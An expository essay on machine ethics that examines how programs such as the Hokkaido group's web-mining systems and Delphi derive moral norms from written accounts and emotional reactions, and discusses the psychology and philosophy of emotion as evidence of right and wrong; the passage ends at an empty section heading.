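# Learning moral norms from written accounts of what people do and how others feel about it

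## What is learned, and from what kind of text?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines able to tell right conduct from wrong. One line of work relies on accounts, which are texts that tell what someone did and what came of it, such as blog posts, short stories or film scripts. A program finds how people reacted to the conduct in many accounts and derives moral norms from those reactions. A moral norm is a rule that some kind of conduct is right, wrong, required or forbidden. *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (Rzepka and Araki, 2005), from Hokkaido University in Japan, proposed the approach in this form. It set out a plan for household robots that would learn what behaviour is acceptable from web pages rather than from a programmer.

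Take the act of stealing money, and imagine a program that searches the web for it and comes across these sentences:

- "He stole the money from his flatmate's drawer and bought a train ticket."
- "When I found out he had stolen my money I was furious, and then just sad."
- "The court gave him six months for stealing money."

The sentence about the train ticket describes a theft and nothing more; nobody in it objects. The flatmate adds feelings, and the court adds a penalty. A human reader puts all this together without effort. A program has to do it in steps, and the steps are much the same across systems that otherwise have little in common:

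1. Find accounts of the act. With a search engine, this means turning "stealing money" into phrases that people really write.
2. Find the reactions, which may be feelings or social consequences such as praise, a scolding or a prison sentence. The train ticket drops out at this point.
3. Classify the reactions. The simplest tool is an emotion lexicon, a list of words and phrases sorted by the emotion they express, so that "furious" counts as anger. A consequence lexicon does the same job for social consequences. ("Six months" ought to count as punishment, but it won't unless something in the program can tell a prison term from a holiday.)
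4. Combine the results into a verdict on the act (good, bad or ambiguous, or a score on a scale) or into a general rule.

In *Machine Moral Development*, Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010) applied such a procedure to this act in Japanese. Their search results contained nine emotion words, five of which expressed anger or sadness. The consequences found were punishment and reprimand. These results look right, but nine words is little evidence for a moral rule, even an uncontroversial one.

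Combining these accounts is difficult. Komuda and colleagues point out that assassins are paid for killing and that accident victims suffer without having done anything wrong. A program that treated reward as "good" and suffering as "bad" would wrongly conclude that the assassins had acted well and the victims had acted badly.

Not every system performs the steps separately. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a system named Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from crowdsourced data. Human contributors had already reacted to the situations, so the program only had to learn which judgement goes with which description. Delphi is built on a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. A language model without this extra training has learned from text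 that mixes accounts and reactions together, and it contains no separate tally that anyone could check.

### Whose feeling is it?

A theft can leave the thief relieved, the victim angry and a neighbour indignant or entertained. Komuda and colleagues therefore distinguish the viewpoints of the Actor who performs an act, the Object to whom it happens and the Spectator who watches. They assume, for instance, that hitting is less unpleasant than being hit, and that winning a lottery is more pleasant than watching someone else win.

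Their results differ, for example, between firing somebody and being fired. For "to fire somebody" they found 40 emotion words, with fear first (7), then joy and excitement (6 each), relief (5) and anger (4). For "to be fired" they found 25, with sadness first (6), then fear (5) and joy (4). They don't list sadness for the person doing the firing.

But changing the grammar of the search phrase doesn't guarantee that the emotion belongs to the right person. The most common emotion for "being deceived" was joy, at 25 of 61. The people deceived seem unlikely to have felt that much joy. Some of it may have belonged to the deceivers, or to people writing about a good prank, but we can't tell from the counts.

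If a program adds up every emotion near the word "steal", the thief's pleasure cancels some of the victim's distress. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, might want roughly that kind of sum. But someone should choose it deliberately, rather than have it result by accident from how the program processes sentences.

### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" is ambiguous. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most of them approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence behaviour by giving evidence of what is likely to work, since whatever everyone is doing is probably sensible, while injunctive norms influence it through the prospect of social sanctions. People confuse the two because what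 a group approves of is often also what its members do.

Cialdini and colleagues used litter to separate the influence of what people do from the influence of what people approve of. Visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and had nowhere to throw it away. When the experimenters had strewn the garage floor with rubbish beforehand, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill; when the floor was clean, 11% did. Among visitors who had just watched someone else drop a handbill, 54% littered when the floor was dirty and 6% when it was clean. The experimenters had changed the evidence about what other people do there, while society's disapproval of littering stayed the same.

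Lying is an example closer to what blogs and stories describe. Most people lie at least occasionally. In a YouGov survey of Americans, only about a fifth said they never do. The Associated Press, in *Lying is always wrong, most of the time*, reported a 2006 poll of 1,000 American adults in which 52% said that lying is never justified. So the descriptive norm is to lie occasionally, while the injunctive norm, at least when the question is that general, is not to lie.

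The evidence on injunctive norms is less clear when the question is specific. In the same poll, 65% said it was sometimes OK to lie to avoid hurting someone's feelings, so at least 17% of respondents gave both answers. In Pew Research Center's *Agree With George Washington*, 43% called lying wrong even when it spares feelings. Ipsos' *Lying* (2016) found that around two-thirds of Americans said lying is sometimes justified, but 86% would not excuse lying to a partner about an affair. Most people therefore condemn "lying" but not complimenting someone on a bad haircut. A program that looks up "telling a lie" may well learn something different from one that looks up the compliment.

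When learning what people do, a program that counts lies rather than the people who tell them will overestimate how much the typical person lies. Past research had put the average at one or two lies a day. A University of Alabama at Birmingham news release (UAB, 2021) describes a study in which more than 630 people kept a diary of their lies for three months. About three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while roughly 6% averaged more than six and accounted for a sizable share of the total.

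Of the three sentences about stolen money, the one about the train ticket is evidence only that someone stole. The ones about the flatmate's anger and the court's sentence are evidence of whether people disapprove. Rzepka and Araki's 2005 design included a measure of each kind. "Positiveness" compared how often people wrote of liking or loving a thing with how often they wrote of disliking or hating it, and was meant to tell good from bad. "Usualness" depended on how often a combination of words occurred, and was meant to tell correct from wrong. Positiveness is closer to an injunctive norm, although liking cold beer (one of their examples) is hardly the same as morally approving of it. Usualness is descriptive, so it can separate correct from wrong only where people mostly do what they approve of. It would fail for lying, which people often do even though they disapprove of it.

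### Writing rules or learning from cases

Programming ethical principles into a machine is a more obvious and direct approach than having it learn ethics from text. It also has the advantage that people can read a rule before the machine runs, argue about it, and predict what the machine will do with it. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) calls this approach top-down and distinguishes it from a bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns how to act from enough correctly labelled data, and from hybrids of the two.

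Programming a machine's responses in advance works best when designers can foresee the situations it will face. The magazine Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can anticipate that a patient will refuse medicine and program the robot's response. Designers can no longer predict what a machine will encounter if it acts more freely and responds to more of its surroundings.

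The rules also contain words that need explaining. Rzepka and Araki considered the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and objected that their robot would have trouble with the verb "harm". They needed a way to calculate who is harming whom, in which situation, and why the robot should do anything about it. Rules also need many exceptions. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Someone could write a rule for bears and children, but the list of such rules would have no obvious end.

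In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology argue that machines should learn human values because programmers can't list every one. Riedl told Vice that no large collection of moral and immoral behaviour exists, but that stories offer plenty of examples of good guys and bad guys.

Learning from cases doesn't require stories or blogs, and *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) lists several systems that used neither. GenEth, by Anderson and Anderson, learns ethical principles from examples; Truth-Teller and Sirocco reason by comparing cases; Guarini trained a neural network on the permissibility of killing and allowing to die. Someone has to select the cases for systems like these and put them into a form the program can use. Blogs and novels already exist in enormous numbers, and many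 include people's reactions to the events they describe. On a slide in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felicific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki (2013) argue that ethical behaviour is hard to program but that most people can judge behaviour properly. They therefore plan to collect people's judgements. In 2005 they had compared ethics with grammar, which people also use competently without having studied it.

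The idea has taken three main forms so far. From 2005 the Hokkaido group searched Japanese web pages, later adding finer emotion categories and social consequences. In 2016 a Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, which has the same title as the paper, announced Riedl and Harrison's system Quixote, which learns acceptable sequences of events from stories. Most of the attention has since moved to language models, which learn either from a dedicated collection of moral judgements, as Delphi did in 2021, or from whatever moral content their general training text contains.

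All of these systems learn from words, which raises the problem of grounding, or connecting words to the things, sensations or actions they stand for. A person connects "burn" with heat, pain and pulling a hand back, but a program that has only read the word connects it with other words. In *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) proposed making up for the missing senses with third-person experience, which is what a reader learns about an event from someone else's account.

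### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the method predicts people's judgements, whether the system understands what it predicts, and whether those judgements are correct are three separate questions. People who argue about these systems often answer one of them with evidence about another.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people for their judgements and count how often the system agrees. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched the human judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. The examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures agreement with one particular pool of contributors. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations of language models focus primarily on this sort of matching.

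A high score on a moral test doesn't show that a model understands morality, because the model may only be imitating moral reasoning. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors call this the "facsimile problem". One way to test for understanding is to remove obvious cues, since a model that always condemns "stealing money" might still miss the theft in an account of a carer who "moves" a patient's savings. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard ethical vignettes, language models generally outperformed people without expertise in ethics. On new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded wording, several of the models did significantly worse than people. The standard vignettes may have been easier for the models because they contained little besides the relevant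 facts. Those models are no longer current, but the test is still a good one.

A system could predict and understand majority opinion perfectly, and the majority could still be wrong. Rzepka and Araki adopted the hypothesis that the majority is always correct, which they admitted was perhaps not perfect, and kept it for as long as it worked. Their example of a popular error was the height of Mount Everest, which they considered harmless, but popular errors about how to treat other people are not harmless in the same way. Jiang and colleagues turn to the philosopher John Rawls, who thought ethics has to work in two directions. People should sometimes change a theory to fit moral common sense, and sometimes reject a widely held belief because it fails the requirements of justice. Delphi works only in the first direction, starting from people's opinions.

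## Why should feelings be evidence of right and wrong?

A program that counts angry words near "stealing money" relies on an assumption, which is that the emotions an act provokes carry information about whether the act is right or wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have defended at least three versions of it:

- The causal claim is that emotions cause moral judgements. Someone reads about the flatmate's drawer, feels angry, and concludes because of the anger that the theft was wrong.
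- The truth claim is that emotions make moral judgements true. Theft is wrong because people disapprove of it, or would if they were calm and well informed, and there is no further fact to discover.
- The sign claim is that emotions are a usable sign of a group's norms. If people somewhere get angry at thieves, they probably have a rule against theft.

Learning norms from text requires only that feelings be signs of right and wrong. Anger could be good evidence of a norm without creating it, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.

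We can put this in terms of probabilities. Let P(anger | condemned) be the share of accounts that contain anger when the group condemns the act, and P(anger | not condemned) the share when it doesn't. Anger is evidence of condemnation if P(anger | condemned) is the larger of the two, and dividing it by the other gives the strength of the evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose anger turns up in 30% of accounts of condemned acts and in 10% of accounts of other acts. Then one angry account triples the odds that the group condemns the act. If fear turns up in 20% of both, a thousand frightened accounts add nothing. (A hundred angry accounts don't triple the odds a hundred times over unless they are independent, and a hundred people reposting the same complaint are not.)

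The ratio is the same whether the anger caused the condemnation or followed from it. It also supports conclusions only about what the group condemns. To conclude that something is wrong, we need a further premise, such as the truth claim or Rzepka and Araki's hypothesis that the majority is right.

### Hume, Smith and their successors

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgements or moral facts depend on emotions. David Hume, in *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening part of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that moral distinctions come from a moral sense and not from reason. His example is a wilful murder. You can go through all the facts, including the motives and the death, without finding the vice among them. You find it when you notice your own feeling of disapproval. (His warning about moving from "is" to "ought" comes in the same part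 of the book.)

For Hume, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling is moral only when we consider a person's character in general and leave our own interests aside. Good wine gives pleasure, but nobody calls it virtuous. By Hume's standard, the flatmate's fury is a little suspect as moral evidence, because the money was his and so his own interests were involved.

Adam Smith built the same restriction into a figure he called the impartial spectator, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). To judge whether someone's anger is justified, we imagine a well-informed bystander with nothing at stake and ask whether the bystander would share it. Komuda and colleagues also use a Spectator viewpoint, but their Spectator is anyone who happens to be watching. Real onlookers have interests and friends, and averaging their feelings doesn't remove these biases. If most of the people who write about evictions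 are landlords, the average feeling about evictions will mostly reflect how landlords feel.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is a modern defender of the causal claim. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, quote his 2001 statement that moral intuitions, including emotions, "come first and directly cause moral judgments". Haidt gives the example of incest, where a person feels a flash of revulsion, knows that something is wrong, and looks for reasons afterwards. The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further and treats the emotion as part of the judgement, so that thinking theft wrong partly consists in being disposed to feel bad about it. Prinz also accepts a form of the truth claim. He thinks that what is wrong depends on the sentiments of the people judging, and can therefore differ between groups.

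Shaun Nichols, in *Sentimental Rules* (2004), argues that moral judgement needs a body of rules as well as feelings. The suffering an earthquake causes upsets us, but we don't think the earthquake did something wrong. He also proposes that feelings influence which rules survive. Comparing an old etiquette manual with modern manners, he found that rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have lasted than other rules. If that pattern is general, it gives the sign claim some support, because rules would tend to cover the actions people feel strongly about. It also suggests that a search for emotions will miss rules that people accept without strong feelings. For example, many people think they ought to declare small amounts of income to the tax office, but few of them write about it with passion.

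Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist whose work dominated the field before Haidt's, thought by contrast that moral judgement came mainly from reasoning. Even if he was right, we could still learn moral norms from blogs, because when people decide by reasoning that an act was wrong and then get angry about it, their anger reveals what they concluded.

### Does the feeling produce the judgement?

The causal claim has weaker and stronger versions. Avramova and Inbar, in *Emotion and moral judgment*, say the least controversial is that emotions follow from moral judgements, as when people see something immoral and feel bad. A stronger version is that emotions amplify judgements, so that an upset person judges a theft more harshly than a calm one. The strongest, which Landy and Goodwin call "moralization", is that a feeling is enough to make an otherwise neutral act seem wrong.

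To test amplification, experimenters make people feel an emotion unrelated to the act they are judging. Disgust suits this better than anger, which people usually feel because they already think someone has done something wrong. A rotting carcass can disgust people without anyone having misbehaved. In one experiment, hypnotised participants felt a pang of disgust whenever they read an innocuous word such as "often", and then judged stories that did or didn't contain it. Other experimenters used a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a bitter drink, or the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.

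Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments, published and unpublished. Disgusted participants judged more harshly by d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' average judgements divided by the typical spread of judgements within a group. This effect is small, explaining about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. The effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. A statistical correction for studies that seemed to be missing from the published literature lowered the estimate to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

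Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 is probably an upper limit, because a participant sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, which is already a moral judgement. They found larger effects for tastes and smells, and a small moralization effect (d = 0.21) in 13 experiments, though this too was weaker in the unpublished ones. They add that their results don't rule out an important role for emotion, since anger that nobody measured might be influencing people's judgements.

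Later correlational evidence looks more favourable to the emotional side. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But this compares different people and doesn't test what happens when someone becomes more disgusted. Landy and Goodwin had already pointed out that the causation could run the other way. People who judge harshly may pay more attention to body odour and dog mess, which they often encounter because someone broke a rule.

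The weak result is awkward for Haidt but fairly good news for mining text, because a feeling that follows a judgement is better evidence of that judgement than a feeling that could have had any cause. If unrelated feelings easily turned into condemnation, a blogger with food poisoning would condemn whatever happened that day, and the program would record a norm against it.

### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

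Experiments on how people learn an unfamiliar group's norms bear directly on the sign claim. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015) repeated a 2013 experiment of this kind with more than 1,100 participants in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States. Participants saw three photographs of a traditional tea ceremony for eight seconds each. In the first two, a group member drank while holding the cup in a particular way, such as in both hands, and the others watched with neutral expressions. In the last, a member held the cup differently, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral.

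Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how far the group saw the last drinker as breaking a convention or norm. The average was 3.82 when the onlookers were angry, 3.17 when they were sad and 2.24 when they were neutral. Sadness was therefore also a sign of a broken norm, but a weaker one than anger. In Greece the two emotions were equally strong signs, which suggests that "sad" should not be given the same weight in every language.

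Participants found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to say what it was. When asked how someone should act to fit in with the group, about 48% of the Germans, around 30% of both the Israelis and the Americans, and 15% of the Greeks described the correct way to hold the cup. Participants were more likely to get the rule right the angrier they thought the onlookers looked, even when the faces were meant to be sad or neutral. How sad the onlookers looked made no difference.

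Hareli and colleagues explain this with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate events. Sadness and anger both involve judging that something unwelcome has happened, but anger can also involve judging that the event violated a norm. An observer who sees the anger can infer that judgment from it.

The emotions of the person who did the deed are also informative. Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022), in *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, chose behaviour that no universal norm covers, such as presenting a very cautious estimate of growth in a board meeting. In one of their studies, 490 Americans read how an employee had supposedly said they would feel about doing such things at their company. Participants then judged how strongly the company disapproved, on a scale from 1 to 5:

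| How the employee would feel | Inferred disapproval (average) |
|---|---|
| Ashamed | 3.94 |
| Sad | 3.59 |
| Anxious | 3.33 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |
| Happy | 2.30 |
| Proud | 2.10 |

This study used emotion words, so it is closer to reading a blog than the tea ceremony study is. Shame also had a stronger effect than embarrassment or anger in separate studies, although the anger was the employee's own, not that of onlookers. In a follow-up, participants thought that breaking a norm causes shame more than sadness, and that disappointment causes sadness more than shame. Participants who read about shame also inferred that the behaviour was uncommon at the company. People therefore infer both the injunctive norm and the descriptive norm from the same feeling, and a program that learns from shame may have trouble telling the two apart.

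Participants in both experiments could tell what each feeling was about, because the onlookers were plainly reacting to the tea drinker and the questionnaire tied each feeling to one act. A program has to work this out from the text. In a blog post about a stolen wallet, for example, the writer may be furious with the thief, the police or the bus company.

### Different emotions for different rules

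If anger is a sign that someone broke a rule, the kind of hostile emotion may also show which kind of rule they broke. In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999) proposed that people feel contempt at violations of community (duty and hierarchy), anger at violations of autonomy (harm and individual rights) and disgust at violations of divinity (purity and sanctity). The moral categories came from the anthropologist Richard Shweder's work with Hindu Indians. Students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima read short descriptions of situations and matched each with a face or a word that suited an onlooker. The textbook chapter *Disgust* reprints some of the descriptions, including one in which a cleaner who thinks nobody is watching sits in the company president's chair.

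The results generally supported the hypothesis in both countries. But students could choose only faces and words that expressed contempt, anger or disgust, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have chosen other emotions, such as sadness or amusement, for the cleaner.

Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014), in *CAD or MAD?*, challenged the link between disgust and divinity. They wrote descriptions of sacrilege that contained nothing likely to carry disease, and asked people what they would feel. People expected to feel little nausea or desire to move away, but a considerable desire to retaliate, which goes with anger. The researchers found a similar pattern after American military personnel burned copies of the Koran. They conclude that anger is the main response to moral violations of every kind.

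The dispute matters for emotion lexicons because the everyday English word "disgusting", as Landy and Goodwin note, covers some of what psychologists would call anger. If a lexicon files "your behaviour is disgusting" under disgust and a program then infers a rule about purity, they could both be wrong, even though the writer has plainly condemned something. *Emotions as guardians of group norms* (2019) nevertheless presents evidence that observers themselves make this sort of inference, connecting anger more with autonomy and disgust more with purity. However, that paper concerns facial and other expressions seen in context, and a list of words provides much less context.

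The distinction between anger and disgust matters less when the question is only whether a group condemns something. The business school IESE describes a study in which 17,774 people in 56 countries reported how appropriate some behaviour was and which of nine emotions it evoked, then chose whether to respond with confrontation, ostracism or gossip. Anger and disgust were the two emotions that led to sanctions. This gives some reason to search for feelings and social consequences together, as the later Hokkaido systems did.

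### Surgery, funerals and revenge

People's feelings about an event can tell a program little about whether they think it is right or wrong. People who write about surgery may write mostly about their fear of pain or of dying, but most of them want the surgeon to go ahead. Accounts of funerals are full of sadness about the death, but the mourners would think worse of the family if there had been no funeral. Someone who describes a successful revenge may be about as delighted in a group that admires the avenger as in one that would call the police.

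None of these feelings settles whether the act is wrong, because each is mainly a response to an outcome. An outcome is bad if people have reason to wish it hadn't happened, whereas an act is wrong if it makes sense to blame someone for it. Either can occur without the other. A patient may die although the surgeon did everything properly, which is a terrible outcome but nobody's fault. Driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone, and the driver's own account of the evening might mention no feeling but relief.

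Anger, guilt, shame and contempt are better evidence of wrongness than sadness or fear because they typically involve a person and a standard as well as an outcome. We feel angry when someone else has broken the standard and guilty when we have broken it ourselves. We feel ashamed when we see ourselves as others would and find that we fall short, and we feel contempt when we look down on someone else for falling short. But people can feel sad about a loss or afraid of a danger without anyone having broken a standard. So among the words that Komuda and colleagues found for stealing money, the angry ones are better evidence that stealing is wrong than the sad ones, and the fear they found for firing somebody is weak evidence about whether firing people is wrong.

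Even the better signs of wrongdoing, which are anger, guilt, shame and contempt, can appear when nobody has done wrong. People get angry at printers, and Rozin and colleagues trace anger back to simple frustration in animals. Survivors of accidents feel guilty about having lived, and people feel ashamed of being poor. Contempt is perhaps the most misleading of the four, since people often feel it towards groups they regard as inferior. If onlookers feel contempt for the cleaner in the president's chair, this is decent evidence that they believe in a hierarchy and that the cleaner has broken one of its rules, but poor evidence that the cleaner did anything wrong.

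A program could avoid some of these mistakes by checking who or what the feeling is about. "I was furious with the surgeon" and "I was furious with the cancer" contain the same emotion word, but only the first expresses blame. Even then, the family may be blaming a surgeon who did nothing wrong, and a program that reads only their side can't tell.

### Fitting feelings and proper feelings

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson identified a further complication in 2000. Whether an emotion is morally acceptable to feel is a different question from whether it fits its object. As Yao explains their distinction, an emotion fits its object if it represents it accurately. Envy fits if your rival has something good that you lack, and amusement fits if the joke is funny.

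An emotion can fit and still be wrong to feel. According to D'Arms and Jacobson, a racist joke may be funny even if there are strong moral reasons not to be amused by it. Conversely, being amused by a shy guest's feeble joke might be kind, but that doesn't make the joke any funnier. They call it the moralistic fallacy to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel, or that it does fit because it would be right to feel.

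People who write about their feelings know that readers may disapprove of those feelings. If a man bullied his children for years and then died, they might think it improper to be angry with the dead and write only about their grief. A program that found no anger and concluded that the bullying was acceptable would make much the same mistake that D'Arms and Jacobson describe, because anger would have been fitting. The joy that Komuda and colleagues found for "being deceived" raises the opposite problem. If some of it was laughter at pranks, it may have been fitting even if the pranks were cruel.

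The distinction might also seem to threaten sentimentalism, because if a feeling can misrepresent its object, it is hard to see how feelings could determine what is good or bad. D'Arms and Jacobson's *Rational Sentimentalism* answers that to be funny is to merit amusement, whether or not anyone laughs. Other sentimentalists can similarly say that an act is wrong if anger at it, or guilt for having done it, would be merited.

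This may be circular, since anger seems to be merited exactly when someone has done wrong. A sentimentalist can reply by first describing anger without mentioning wrongness, for example by its typical causes and the urge to retaliate, and then asking which acts merit it. But it isn't clear that anyone can answer that question without relying on moral beliefs they already have.

Even if that reply works, a program that searches for emotion words counts the anger people expressed, while a sentimentalist of this kind cares about the anger an act merits. Ten thousand angry posts about two men holding hands are good evidence that many people object. To learn whether the act merits any anger, someone would have to look at the reasons behind the objections, and the posts may contain no good ones.

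## How did the first systems get verdicts from blogs?

The Hokkaido programs count the feelings people express, whether or not the act merits them. Rafal Rzepka, Kenji Araki and their colleagues built several versions for Japanese from 2005 on. All of them followed much the same basic steps of finding accounts, classifying the reactions and combining them into a verdict. But the group kept changing the source of the text, the grammar of the search phrases, the word lists and the rule for turning counts into a verdict, and these choices made a large difference. In one test, shortening a word list raised the share of correct verdicts from 40.7% to 77%.

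### Liking beer

The 2005 design grew out of a conversational program. Rzepka and Araki had tried to give it the average personality of a Japanese internet user, whom they called "Mr. Internet". If most users wore jeans and liked beer, so did he. This proved harder than they expected, and they turned the same statistics to the safety of household robots. Their formula for Positiveness, which was their measure of good and bad, uses four counts from the web:

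Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

Each word in the formula stands for the number of times it occurs with the thing being judged. The weight of 1.3 makes love and hate count for more than liking and dislike, though Rzepka and Araki don't explain why they chose that number. Suppose people write that they like cold beer 1,000 times, love it 200 times, dislike it 100 times and hate it 50 times. The formula gives 165 / 1,260, or about 0.13. If warm beer had the opposite counts, it would score about 7.6. So Positiveness as printed goes up when people dislike something. Rzepka and Araki treat a low value as a reason for the robot to act, so the numerator and denominator are presumably swapped.

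The robot would try to keep its user feeling good. If he said he was cold, it would look up whether being cold is unpleasant, search for what people usually do about it, and propose something it could do itself. Rzepka and Araki expected many exceptions. Most people enjoy sweets, but the mother of a small child may think of the child's teeth. "Escaping" is neutral on its own but bad during a robbery, so they also wanted the program to collect scripts, or typical sequences of events.

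Rzepka and Araki suggested that a robot could be made safer by having it ignore options that people hardly ever mention. The web contained about 40.9 times as much about what to do when you cut your finger as about what to do when you rule the world, so this rule would discourage world domination. But it would also discourage the right response to any emergency too rare for people to have written about. In 2005 all of this was still a plan, and they had not yet tested it on moral questions.

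### A bacterium and a calculus

By 2009 the plan included a web crawler, a program that moves from page to page collecting text. Rzepka and colleagues called it Bacteria Lingualis and imagined it as a microbe living in the soup of the web. It had four parts:

- The Flagellum moved it through the web.
- Affect Receptors sorted each written experience into ten kinds of emotion.
- The Concrete and Abstract Knowledge Memory stored both particular examples and general conclusions from them.
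- The Good Feeling Pursue Cell acted as a "utilitarian instinct" when another program, such as a robot's, used the knowledge.

They wanted the crawler to acquire moral rules by learning the affective meaning of acts, or the emotions that go with them in people's accounts. They presumed that most people follow the Golden Rule and treat others as they would like to be treated. They published this as a short abstract without results.

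Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009) gave a more technical description the same year in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*. Their program took an actor, an object and an action. It classified the actor, A, by searching for "A has lied" and "to keep A" (as one keeps a dog). If the first phrase got more than 20 hits, A was a human. If the second did, A was an animal. Anything else was a thing. They report an accuracy of 90% for animals, 70% for things and 60% for humans. The low accuracy for humans is a problem because the program has to work out who is harming whom. They expected over 90% in each category if they used three such phrases instead of one.

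The program then searched for the action with the actor, with the object and with both, and collected the text that followed. It counted emotion words and also expressions such as "not allowed" and "should". This was a good idea because someone who writes that you aren't allowed to do something states a norm directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from a feeling.

To get from these counts to a degree of wrongness, the group turned to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. His "felicific calculus" measures a pleasure or pain by seven variables, and Rzepka and colleagues had a plan for each:

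| Variable | What it measures | Planned evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | How closely actor and object are related |
| Duration | How long it lasts | How long the action lasts |
| Certainty | How likely it is | Verb forms such as "perhaps" |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | Time relations in the text |
| Fecundity | Whether more of the same will follow | Emotion words in the consequences |
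| Purity | Whether the opposite feeling will stay away | Emotion words in the consequences |
| Extent | How many people it affects | Number of actors and objects |

They thought the final score might be just a sum, with other factors making the terms larger or smaller. If a pain is certain not to happen, its length shouldn't matter, but in a plain sum a long impossible pain would still count for more than a short impossible one. It would make more sense to multiply intensity, duration, probability and the number of people for each pleasure or pain, and then add up the results.

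The calculus remained mostly a plan. In *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki described an algorithm that searches a collection of blogs for how people usually feel when something happens, why someone did it and what could follow. By 2014 the group had a program that estimated durations, a simple way of counting people and a list of adverbs that strengthen an opinion. In 2015 they were still working to apply the calculus's variables to their moral judgement system, and the tests below don't use them.

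### Nine words about stealing money

Komuda and colleagues produced results in 2010, using a technique that Wenhan Shi and others had developed for finding the emotions that go with a sentence. They illustrate it with the phrase "stealing money" (*okane wo nusumu*).

MeCab, a standard tool for Japanese, first splits the phrase into words and identifies the verb. The program then attaches five endings to the verb in turn: *-te*, *-to*, *-node*, *-kara* and *-tara*. They mean roughly "because", "when", "if" or "and then", so this gives five openings for a sentence about what came of stealing money. The program searches Yahoo! Japan for each one and collects the snippets, the short extracts shown with the results. Komuda and colleagues give the limit as 100 snippets per phrase (500 in all) in one place and 500 per phrase (2,500 in all) in another.

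Next, the program searches the snippets for words and phrases from an emotion lexicon. The lexicon comes from a dictionary of emotive expressions that Akira Nakamura compiled from Japanese literature and contains 2,100 items in ten classes: dislike (532), excitement (269), gloom (232), joy (224), anger (199), fondness (197), fear (147), surprise (129), relief (106) and shame (65). Some are ordinary words like *ureshii* (happy), and others are idioms for having the creeps or being in a towering rage.

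These classes only partly suit moral questions. Anger, guilt, shame and contempt are better signs of wrongdoing than sadness or fear, but Nakamura's list has no separate class for guilt or contempt, and shame has the fewest entries. The list also has more unpleasant items than pleasant ones, with 1,175 in the five clearly unpleasant classes and 527 in joy, fondness and relief combined. Someone would have to check whether this biases the verdicts, since a few common words can appear more often in actual text than hundreds of rare ones.

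The program also looks for words from a consequence lexicon, which the group wrote themselves. It has 134 items in five opposing pairs:

- praise (18) and reprimands (33)
- awards (25) and penalties (15)
- social approval (8) and disapproval (8)
- legal (8) and illegal (8)
- forgivable (6) and unforgivable (5)

The pairs come from Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops in stages. Small children try to avoid punishment. Later they consider what they stand to gain, then whether others will think them good, and then law and order. Some people go on to think in terms of a social contract and finally of universal principles. Komuda and colleagues give an example of how the earliest stage goes wrong. If a boy's parents ground him for a day for killing his hamster but for a week for spoiling his dinner with sweets, he will conclude that eating the sweets was worse.

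The lexicon uses Kohlberg's vocabulary more than his theory. His stages classify the reasons people give, so two people at different stages can agree that stealing is wrong, one because of prison and the other on principle. A program that counts the word "prison" bases its verdict on punishment, like the child with the hamster, however many blogs it processes. Komuda and colleagues seem aware of this, since they note that for Kohlberg the justification matters, not the judgement itself. But it's hard to see which words a program could count to detect a principle.

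Finally, the program ranks the emotions it has found. For "stealing money" it found nine emotion words. Komuda and colleagues count three for anger and two for sadness in their explanation of the matching step, but two for anger and three for sadness in the ranking that follows. In their appendix, anger has three again. The slip is minor, but with only nine words, moving one from anger to sadness changes which emotion comes first.

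### From a ranking to a verdict

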